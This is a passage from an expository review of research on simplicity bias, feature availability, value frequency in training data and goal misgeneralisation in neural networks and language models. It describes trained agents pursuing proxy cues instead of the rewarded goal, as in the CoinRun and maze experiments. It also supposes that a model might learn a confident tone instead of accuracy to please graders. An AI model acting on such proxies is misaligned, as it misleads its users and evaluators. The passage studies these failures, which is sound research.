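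In one task, the network sorted ten kinds of image into two groups of five. When it first performed as well as the linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80% of its performance, whereas a random classifier of equal quality would have accounted for only 31%. The network had therefore learned something close to one particular simple rule. When training continued until the network fitted every training example, it still did well on the cases that the linear classifier got right, so later learning had added to the simple rule without undoing it.

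### An experiment with one simple feature and 49 complex ones

Learning a simple rule first does little harm if the network later learns the complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found cases where it never does. In one experiment, each example was a list of 50 numbers with a positive or negative label, and the simple feature was also the least reliable.

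The first number was the simple feature. In 90% of examples it lay between 0.1 and 1 if the label was positive, and between −1 and −0.1 if the label was negative. In the other 10% it lay between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the label. A single cut at zero gives the right answer 95% of the time, because it is right on all of the first group and half of the second.

Each of the other 49 numbers was enough on its own to classify every example correctly, but only with a complex rule. Its values fell into seven separate bands, labelled alternately positive and negative, so reading the label from it takes six cuts.

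The researchers then mixed the 50 numbers with a random rotation, so that no single input to the network corresponded to one feature. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, searching over four training settings to get the best performance from each network. After training, they replaced the simple feature in each test example with a value drawn at random from the whole dataset, which removed its connection to the label, and measured accuracy again. They did the same with the complex features.

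| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 98–100% |
| New examples | 94–95% |
| New examples, simple feature randomised | 50% |
| New examples, all 49 complex features randomised | Essentially unchanged |
| New examples, for networks trained without the simple feature | 100% |

The networks relied entirely on the simple feature, although using any of the other 49 would have raised their accuracy by 5 percentage points. They were large enough and had enough data to learn the complex features, since they learned them perfectly once the simple one was gone. The simple rule is right on at most 95% of examples, so to reach the accuracy they did in training, the networks must have fitted most of the remaining examples in a way that did not work on new ones, probably by memorising them.

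Shah and colleagues got similar results when all the features were perfectly reliable. With one simple feature and 249 complex ones, the network still used only the simple one. They also made images by placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Neither averaging several separately trained networks nor training on inputs altered to cause mistakes got the networks to use the complex features.

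Frequency cannot explain these results, because every feature was present in every example. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) makes the related point that a network can do worse on one group in a dataset just because that group's examples are more complex for the network, even when the groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut.

### Reliable features and available features

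A feature's complexity is one of several things that affect how easily a network uses it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. The networks mainly represented colour when colour and shape always went together, and shape when shape and texture always went together.

Hermann and Lampinen found the same ranking in untrained networks. They fitted a linear readout to the internal activity of a network with random weights, and it recovered colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. Training strengthened the feature that the network came to rely on and sometimes made the other feature harder to recover than before training, even though both features predicted the label perfectly.

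Another experiment compared an easy feature with a more reliable one that was right 90% of the time but required the network to combine several inputs. The network used the harder feature when the easy one was little better than chance, but relied mainly on the easy one when it was right 80% of the time. The network had only 256 training examples, which may have favoured the easy feature.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish *predictivity* (how reliably a feature indicates the label) from *availability* (how easily a network can extract it). In their main experiments, they made a feature more available by multiplying its values by a constant. They gave networks one feature that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 85% of the time but was 64 times larger. The networks relied on the larger feature more than the statistically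 best classifier would. This bias grew with the number of layers and almost vanished in networks without nonlinear functions.

For very wide networks with a single hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for which of two features matters more. The rule multiplies each feature's scale by the distance, in standard deviations, from each label's average to the midpoint between the two averages, and the feature with the larger product matters more. This distance is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right 60% of the time, so the weaker feature dominates once its scale is about five times larger. The rule rests on several approximations and predicts only the direction of the bias, not its size.

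In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues found that a network relied too much on a large circle even when a smaller square predicted the label better. In pictures of birds, networks used the background more than its reliability justified. When the background suggested the wrong label, shrinking it or removing its colour helped the networks classify the bird more accurately. Similar effects appeared in networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they are not limited to networks that start from random weights.

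Something similar could happen in written responses. A confident tone is present throughout an answer, while the answer's accuracy may depend on a single figure. Tone could then be the more available feature, even if graders care more about accuracy and usually reward it.

### How an early feature suppresses a later one

Networks learn by reducing their errors, so a feature that removes most of the errors leaves little to drive the learning of others. With the usual measure of error, each example's effect on training is proportional to the probability the network still assigns to the wrong answer. At the start of a yes-or-no task, this probability is about 50%. Once an easy feature has cut it to 1%, the effect is fifty times weaker, and a harder feature that would give the same answer develops very slowly, if at all. Hermann and colleagues credit Pezeshki and colleagues with an earlier theory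 of this kind, in which training captures some predictive features and misses others.

This explanation seems incomplete for the noisy feature in the worked example. The simple rule keeps making mistakes there, and those mistakes should keep pushing the network towards the complex features. Memorising the difficult examples would also remove that push, which is consistent with the high accuracy on the training data.

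Suppression depends on the features competing to predict the same label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition by giving the network a separate output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but ended with perfect accuracy on both.

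Even so, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the network's internal activity. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. *Representation biases* (2025) discusses these results and suggests that hard features can also be represented in more ways than easy ones.

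Lampinen and colleagues then varied frequency while holding difficulty constant, so that some features were present in 50% of examples and others in 10%. The networks again became perfectly accurate on all of them, but they represented the rare features more weakly. In a related test, changing a network's answer about a hard feature took a much smaller adjustment to its internal activity than changing its answer about an easy one. The researchers suggest that this might affect how robust a feature is, but they did not test whether further training would remove the hard feature sooner.

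The effect has exceptions. Some image networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. Simple networks trained with Adam and dropout (a method that switches off random units during training) represented the hard features slightly more strongly than the easy ones. The order in which a network learns features therefore doesn't always predict which ones it represents most strongly after training.

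More data can also end the suppression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the data, counting both the bits needed to state a rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A more complex rule takes more bits to state, but it shortens the total if it saves even more bits on corrections. Those savings grow with the amount of data, so learners should move from shortcuts to complex features. In tests on partly artificial data, networks changed features in the order the theory predicted.

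In a rough calculation for the noisy example, the simple rule leaves the label undecided in 10% of examples, so corrections take an average of 0.1 bits per example. A complex rule that takes 1,000 more bits to state makes up for its extra length after 10,000 examples. If the simple feature were absent, the learner would need a full bit for each label, and a complex rule of 1,000 bits would make up for its length after 1,000 examples. On this account, replacing a mostly reliable cue takes about ten times as much data as learning the value when no cue is available.

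Developers may be able to speed up the change by altering the mix of training examples. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes training a small model first and recording how quickly its error falls on each example. The developer then repeats or rephrases the difficult examples when training the main model, so that it learns easy and difficult features at more similar speeds.

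### The same order in language models

Some of these results extend to language models. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, by Belrose and colleagues, covers both images and text. For images, the researchers edited pictures of one class so that the averages and correlations of their pixels matched those of another class. An edited aeroplane might have the pixel statistics of a bird but still look like an aeroplane. After about 1,000 training steps, the best networks assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to the class whose statistics had been matched, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to these statistics.

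For text, the simplest statistic is how often each word or word fragment occurs, and the next is how often each pair occurs. Belrose and colleagues generated one kind of text that matched only the single frequencies and another that also matched the pair frequencies. They tested both on checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The models first got better at predicting the generated text, and did best after roughly 64 to 256 training steps, with performance peaking earlier on the first kind than on the second. They then got worse until about step 1,000, as they came to depend on more complex patterns that the generated text lacked. Later they improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier parts.

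This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that networks retain simple rules, but the tests differ. Nakkiran and colleagues used ordinary images, which contained both simple and complex patterns. Belrose and colleagues removed the complex patterns, so their models could no longer use what they had learned later in training. A network can keep giving the answers a simple rule would give after it has stopped relying on that rule alone. By analogy, a chatbot that first learned courtesy as a set of stock phrases might remain courteous after it came to rely on something else.

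A broader study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), supports this order in language models. It analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints from three kinds of model. In all three kinds, predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Word frequency, the frequency of short sequences and similarity in meaning to the context could explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions for individual words. This figure does not show that values are equally superficial, because an honest reply and a flattering one may differ in only a few words.

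Larger models are not clearly less biased towards simplicity. Belrose and colleagues found that size made little difference to the learning curves of their image networks. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, among models that predict sequences of measurements, larger ones produced simpler continuations more consistently than smaller ones.

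The evidence from language models is mostly observational. Michaelov and colleagues compared existing models and did not vary one feature while holding the others fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, notes that controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence, but researchers rarely make them at a realistic scale because of the cost.

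### How far the results apply to values

Most of the small networks started from random weights and had to build a feature before they could use it. A pretrained language model already has concepts such as honesty and cruelty, so learning a value may only mean connecting an existing concept to behaviour. If so, the number of steps needed to compute the concept from raw text may matter little.

Earlier training can change what a network learns easily. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), language models learned ordinary language better after first training on an artificial language of matched brackets. Imitations of this language that kept its short-range statistics but not the matching rule helped less, so the benefit came partly from the rule.

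In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, networks favoured whichever feature a simple readout could recover most accurately before training. If the same is true of values in post-training, a researcher could measure how accurately a readout recovers each value from the pretrained model and predict that the model will learn the most recoverable ones first. This extrapolates from networks with random weights to pretrained models. Another reason for caution is that Lampinen and colleagues' networks used weakly represented features with perfect accuracy.

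The finding that learning one feature can suppress another applies more naturally to a value and its cue than to two values. Accuracy and a confident tone can both predict which answer a grader prefers, just as colour and shape can both predict a label. Courtesy and refusing dangerous requests usually matter for different requests, so learning one does little to reduce the training pressure to learn the other. The form of training could change this, though the small-network experiments did not test it. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a target for every word, which is a little like having separate outputs. Reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole response, so a value that already earns high scores might leave little pressure to learn others.

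Values are also much harder to define than the features in these experiments. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers used partly artificial datasets because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. Shah and colleagues could rank their features by counting cuts, but there is no such count for honesty. They could also randomise one feature and leave the other 49 untouched, whereas someone testing a chatbot has to write cases in which honesty and a suspected cue call for different answers. Those cases will miss any cue the tester did not think of.

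## Experiments that vary how much a value appears in training data

Frequency is easier to control in language models than simplicity, because researchers can change how many training examples favour a value without defining how complex the value is. In experiments published in 2026, researchers did this with political and social opinions, which they mixed in known proportions, and with compassion for animals, which they added to models using specially written documents.

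### Two groups' opinions in eleven proportions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from surveys of American adults. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school diploma or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides of the scale, leaving 104 to 200 questions per pair of groups. They reserved half of these for testing and reworded each of the others in 25 ways to make training examples.

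Liu and colleagues trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and OLMo), starting from versions that had only been pretrained. They kept the number of examples fixed, at 2,500 for party, 1,950 for education and 1,300 for religion, and varied only the share with the first group's answer, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They used five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then RL, SFT then RL then DPO, and SFT then DPO then RL. In the main experiments, every stage before the last used a half-and-half mixture, so the results show the effect of the last stage.

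The *agreement score* is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's. If a model gives the Democratic answer to 60 questions, the Republican answer to 30 and some other answer to 10, its score is 60/90, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the model agrees with both groups equally often.

The *amplification score* measures how much further the model leans towards the majority view in its training examples than the examples themselves did. If the share p of examples from the first group is above 50%, the amplification score is the agreement score minus p; if p is below 50%, it is p minus the agreement score. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers has an amplification score of 15 percentage points if its agreement score is 0.85, and −10 points if its agreement score is 0.60, although it still leans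 Democratic in the second case.

The table shows amplification scores averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups, excluding the 0%, 50% and 100% mixtures. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, RL | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | +4.4 | −10.3 |
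| SFT, RL, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On reworded versions of training questions, the models exaggerated the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and sequence. On the other questions, they usually leaned the same way as the training examples but less strongly.

### Why the models exaggerated the majority

Much of the exaggeration probably comes from counting only a model's most likely answer. If a model trained on a 60:40 mixture gives the Democratic answer to every question a probability of 60%, it has learned the mixture exactly, but its most likely answer is always Democratic, so its agreement score is 1. Llama scored 0.72 after SFT on that mixture. Chance may explain part of the gap, because with only 25 versions of each question, a random assignment of answers would give about 15% of the questions a Republican majority.

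Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the model's probabilities for all the options with the spread of answers in each group. Amplification fell for every sequence, most for SFT, but did not disappear. They concluded that counting top answers was not the cause.

However, their alternative score can also exaggerate. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and a model gives yes a probability of 60%. The model is 5 points from the Democrats and 15 from the Republicans. The score is the difference between those distances, 10 points, divided by the distance between the groups, also 10 points, so the model counts as wholly Democratic. A model that reproduced a 60:40 mixture exactly would therefore still appear to amplify it. This could matter because the two groups answered many of the survey questions in similar proportions.

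The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models trained on written reasoning and reasoned before answering. Their agreement scores stayed close to the share of examples in training. Reasoning may lead the model to commit to one side of each question, and to pick each side about as often as the training examples did. If so, the model's underlying lean matches the training mixture, and answering directly exaggerates it.

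The training method also matters. In the form of RL that Liu and colleagues used, the model gives eight answers to a question, and training strengthens those that score above the average of the eight. If nearly all eight are the same, their scores barely differ and the model learns little. DPO leaves the model very confident, even after training on a balanced mixture, which may be why RL amplified least when it followed DPO.

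For questions outside the training set, the lean grew mainly as the mixture went from 30% to 70% Democratic, and changed little beyond that range. This is plausibly because the models had to infer each group's answer from a general lean, though the paper does not test this. Suppose this lean matches the Democratic answer on 70% of new questions. Once it is strong enough to decide the model's top answers, the agreement score is about 0.70, and more Democratic examples can't raise it. With a 90% Democratic mixture, the amplification score would then be −20 points.

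The models may not have learned opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so models trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. The models had apparently learned to choose certain option numbers, which on these scales often correspond to how strong an opinion is. The researchers found that ordinary instruction-trained models were also sensitive to option order. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how a model responds to the share of examples, but weaker evidence that a political or religious outlook carries over to new questions.

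### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues tested how hard a preference is to remove. They used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version further on every mixture. A second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% could bring all eleven to equal agreement, and the preference a model started with made almost no difference.

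DPO preserved much more of the earlier preference. A balanced mixture left the models' preferences close to where they began, and a model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing examples to return to 0.5. RL after SFT gave similar results, except that in the most extreme cases no mixture brought the preference back to 0.5.

The sequences that combined DPO and RL were the least effective. With RL last, no mixture restored equal agreement for 4 of Llama's 11 starting versions, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo's. With DPO last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. A method that barely exaggerates its current examples can therefore still strongly preserve an old preference. The same property of RL may explain both results, since RL has almost no other answer to strengthen when a model always gives the same one.

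Training settings may explain some of these differences. Liu and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and RL. Learning rates are not directly comparable across methods, but SFT might erase old preferences less thoroughly with smaller steps.

A preference also lasted longer when successive stages had all supported it. The researchers trained models on 40 examples that favoured the opposing group and counted how many of their answers switched sides. When later stages had preserved a clear early preference, 20% of answers switched in Qwen and 26% in OLMo, compared with 55% and 64% when later stages had changed it. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore differ greatly in how long their preferences last.

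A preference can spread even without examples that mention it. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 ordinary questions about general knowledge, mathematics or the meaning of sentences, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up a little of their teachers' leanings. On the covered questions, the average gap was 63 percentage points between the teachers and 1.5 to 5.6 points between the models they taught. Counting only examples that visibly bear on a value would miss this effect.

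### Speciesist bias in finished models

Concern for animals is a useful test of whether frequency limits which values models learn, because people seem to write far less about animal welfare than about human welfare. The advocacy and research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning says the difference is orders of magnitude, but gives no measurement. If frequency is a limit, models should show only weak concern for animals.

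Speciesism is discrimination based on species. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) argued that language models promote it in many ways, and included a test of Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements. In the broadest later test, *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave 17 models, the newest from mid-2025, 1,003 statements such as praise for a pigskin jacket or for goose liver. On average, the models classified 86% as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. More capable models did not consistently condemn more of the statements.

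Other tests gave mixed results. Seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7 on a speciesism questionnaire, making them less speciesist than American adults, who had averaged about 3.6. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they almost always chose one human over several dogs or pigs, or even a hundred, and did so more consistently than people. They showed no preference between a human and a chimpanzee described as having equal mental capacities, and five of the seven chose the chimpanzee when it had the greater capacities. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species, though mentioning capacity in the question may have drawn attention to it.

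In a writing task, four models approved of or neutrally continued about 59% of openings about killing, processing or eating farmed animals. They refused about 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. Their moral judgements also followed Western custom. The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat.

These differences are hard to explain by how often each topic appears in training data. People surely write much more about eating meat than about wearing fur, yet the models condemned eating meat the least. The share of writing on each topic that expresses disapproval would be a better predictor, though the study did not examine training data. Jotautaitė and colleagues only speculate that human writing and post-training aimed at human preferences cause the differences.

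A model's actions may also differ from what it writes about animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier tests score written answers, so they do not show whether concern for animals affects a model's actions when it can use tools.

### Adding documents about compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to strengthen this concern with synthetic documents, which another AI model writes for training. They belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and advocate for animals. They also wrote the main test, a set of 26 questions called ANIMA, and revised it while running the experiments. An AI judge marks each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considers the interests of animals and whether it avoids unwarranted certainty. Nobody had checked the judge's marks against those of human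 experts when the paper appeared. None of this invalidates the results, but they would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the cause replicated them.

The documents resembled institutional reports and policy papers. They presented concern for welfare as part of competent decision-making, without telling the reader to care about animals, and claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The experimenters trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 such documents and another on about 2,500 pairs of questions and compassionate answers. To see what would last, they then trained both copies on general instructions unrelated to animals.

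| When tested | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the general training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 general examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 general examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents initially scored much higher than the model trained on question-and-answer pairs, but most of this advantage disappeared during the first 2,500 general examples. The remaining gap closed because the question-and-answer model's score rose, rather than because the document-trained model's score fell further. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that general training raised the score of a model without compassion training from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, so the test partly measures skill at answering questions. Both models in the table had trained on material favourable to animals, and their equal final scores show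 that the documents lost their advantage, but don't show that either model lost all its concern for animals.

As a control, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the same process to make documents about urban density, which they regarded as politically similar to animal welfare. The model trained on animal welfare scored 55.7% on ANIMA, compared with 44.8% for the control. According to the summary on their website, these scores came after further instruction training. The animal welfare model also showed more compassion for humans on a separate 15-question test, both before and after general training, although the documents never mentioned humans. The paper reports many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number, which makes the marginal results less secure. Even so, the control suggests that the content had an effect beyond that of training on more documents.

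The comparison between documents and questions is much less clear. The number of examples was similar, but the documents contained 5.12 million tokens (words or parts of words) related to compassion, while the answers contained 0.19 million. The format, content and degree of repetition also differed. The documents might have worked better because they were documents, or because they supplied 27 times as much text.

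The content of the documents mattered even when their number was the same. In another experiment, two models each trained on 5,400 documents favourable to animals, and the one whose documents linked compassion to AI assistants became noticeably more compassionate. Which model wrote the documents also made a difference. With identical templates, documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of those results came from a single training run.

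*Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) varied the wording more precisely, using pairs of passages about the same animals and situations that differed in one feature, such as whether they used moral words. Each training set had 100 passages of about 140 characters. The researchers measured how much more probability a model assigned to a conclusion favourable to animals than to an alternative that acknowledged the same concern but rejected it. The conclusion and the alternative used nearly the same vocabulary about animals, so a model could not score well just because training had made those words more probable.

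Before this training, a small Llama model preferred the favourable conclusion in 48 of 50 cases, with an average score of 0.77. Training on passages with moral words raised the score to 0.89, and training on their neutral counterparts lowered it to about 0.72. Passages with confident wording, evaluation or emotion also led to higher scores than passages without them, while hedging led to lower scores. The effects were mostly in the same direction in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but several were much smaller.

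Most of the training sets lowered the small model's score. Even the passages with emotional words reduced it to 0.66, and the same passages without those words to 0.49. Training on a hundred more passages about animals could therefore make a model less favourable to animals. The experiment had no comparison set on an unrelated topic, so some of the drop may come from training on any small, narrow collection.

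Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position when the text asserts one. This explains the moral words reasonably well but fits the other features less well. Their example of confident wording, in which sensors have conclusively confirmed that an animal is trapped in a ventilation shaft, states a fact, not a moral position.

The high starting scores show that the models already favoured animals in this test after pretraining alone, so the scarcity of relevant text had not prevented them from learning the position. A Llama model without compassion training scored only 10.2% on ANIMA, perhaps because ANIMA measures whether a model raises the issue in a written answer, while this test measures whether it chooses a favourable conclusion. The favourable conclusions were also slightly more direct in style, which could have made them more probable for reasons unrelated to animals.

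### Count, share or training stage

The number of examples explains little by itself in these studies. Sets of equal size had different effects depending on who wrote them, how they used moral language and whether they mentioned AI assistants. The number may still matter, but a fair test would increase the number of otherwise similar documents in steps and measure the value after each step, which the animal experiments did not do.

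A value's share of the training data explains the opinion experiments well if we count only examples where the values conflict. Liu and colleagues added up to 12,500 general-knowledge questions to 2,500 examples about party opinions. This reduced the opinion examples from all of the training data to as little as a sixth of it, but the models still followed and exaggerated the majority opinion almost as strongly. The added questions did not change the ratio of Democratic to Republican answers. This fits the earlier Bayesian calculation, in which examples that do not distinguish between two rules do not change the relative odds of those rules.

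The number of opinion examples was also constant in that test, so it rules out only their share of the whole training set as an explanation. Religion had roughly half as many examples as party and gave about equally strong results, but it also had about half as many questions. Each question had 25 versions in both cases, so a model saw each question equally often. The experiments therefore don't show whether 70% of 100 examples would have the same effect as 70% of 10,000.

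The document-trained model lost much of its initial gain in compassion for animals after further training on examples that were about other things and did not generally argue against animal welfare. The value's share of the training data cannot easily explain this loss, but the timing of the unrelated examples may. Liu and colleagues mixed unrelated questions in with the opinions and found little change, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh put unrelated examples after the documents and found a large change. The two studies used different models, tests and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

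The kind of later training also matters. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, SFT greatly reduced compassion but RL for general helpfulness did not. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that SFT overwrites an existing preference most easily. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), by Jasmine Brazilek and Juliana Seawell, reports that SFT on examples of general helpfulness eroded compassion for animals more than SFT on coding examples did. Standard tests of helpfulness and safety did not reveal the loss. The study used one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of midtraining documents.

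It remains unclear whether midtraining makes a value more durable than post-training does. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite work by Tice and colleagues in which the effects of similar documents survived later SFT. They suggest that the order of training could explain why their own results differ. Tice and colleagues started from models with no instruction training, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared training on documents with training on questions and answers in a model that had already been instruction-trained. If so, their experiment introduced the documents too late to show the effect of true midtraining.

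## Experiments in which a value and a visible cue point the same way

The opinion and animal experiments varied how often training favoured a value. Other researchers instead train a system on data in which following a value and following a cue always lead to the same choice, so both explanations fit the data equally well. They then test the system on cases where the two lead to different choices and record which one it follows.

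*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. Such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof shows only that this can happen, but the experiments can show which goal the agent learns.

### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this kind with trained agents, and later tests of values use the same design. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels, always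 with the coin against the wall at the right end, so getting the coin and going to the far right earned the same reward on every level.

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward was correct throughout.

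An agent that runs right will pick up many coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a crude policy that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. They think the difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level it jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have slightly influenced even agents that mostly ignored it.

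"Go to the far right" is also only an approximate description of what the agents learned. The training method used two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. The two components had therefore learned different cues, so even a small agent may not have a single learned value.

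In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is clearly right, but the result matches Hermann and Lampinen's finding that image networks favour colour over shape.

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to pursue a cue instead of the intended value when the cue is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives the agent something to aim at more often. They illustrate the second reason with a maze of keys and chests, where each chest takes one key to open and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although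 it needed only half of them.

### How many unusual levels it takes

The cue's advantage in CoinRun was easy to weaken. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin never left the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agents still learned to collect coins anywhere. In mazes, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

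In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the cue, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, agents needed a share of about 10% in two games and about 1% in a third to learn the goal rather than the cue, so 2% is not a general threshold.

If the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the reward it could have earned. If training stops at any behaviour within 2% of the best possible, it may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Their proof, like the formal result on ambiguity, shows only that the agent could learn the cue.

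The maze results suggest that the share of examples in which value and cue disagree matters as well as the number, which was what counted in the earlier Bayesian calculation. Agents in these games see new mazes throughout training, so a longer run includes more unusual mazes even if their share stays the same. Yet in the game that needed only 1% unusual mazes, training for substantially longer made agents only slightly more robust. This may be because every ordinary maze rewards running to the corner again. By contrast, the general-knowledge questions that Liu and colleagues added to their opinion examples favoured neither side and had little effect.

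Developers can also select training levels by *regret*, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible reward on a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried several versions of this method. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the method keeps training it on those mazes until it learns to go for the cheese. In the first cheese game, every version worked when 1% of the mazes were unusual. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of unusual levels the researchers tested.

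That version calculated the exact best score for every level, which developers can rarely do in realistic tasks. In the game with keys and chests, a similar version that estimated the best score did worse than ordinary training. All versions also rely on the reward being correct on the unusual levels.

Armstrong and colleagues instead had their agent look at 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and produce two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for. A person could then pick the right one from a pair of images. The agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels after that single choice, and in 65.4% when it pursued both hypotheses at once without it. The method is the proprietary product of the company that tested it, and the paper covers only one game. Still, the result suggests the original training contained enough information to form the right hypothesis,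 but not enough to select it.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the design of the coin experiment to moral values such as justice, honesty and avoiding harm. In one example, a patient always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options, and those doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learned the patient's reason would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learned the cue would recommend only family doctors.

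The benchmark pairs eleven values with 20 superficial features of AI assistants, such as formal or informal language. Six of the values come from the moral duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, and five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. In the examples, a user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The test question swaps the styles, so the user must choose between a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally and a fair one that writes formally. A model that predicts the user will choose the harm-avoiding assistant has followed the value, and one that predicts the fair assistant has followed the cue. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.50.

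Each prompt contained up to 40 examples and one test question. The scenarios came from eight areas of work, including healthcare, law and finance. A language model wrote the options, so the researchers ran three checks with people recruited online:

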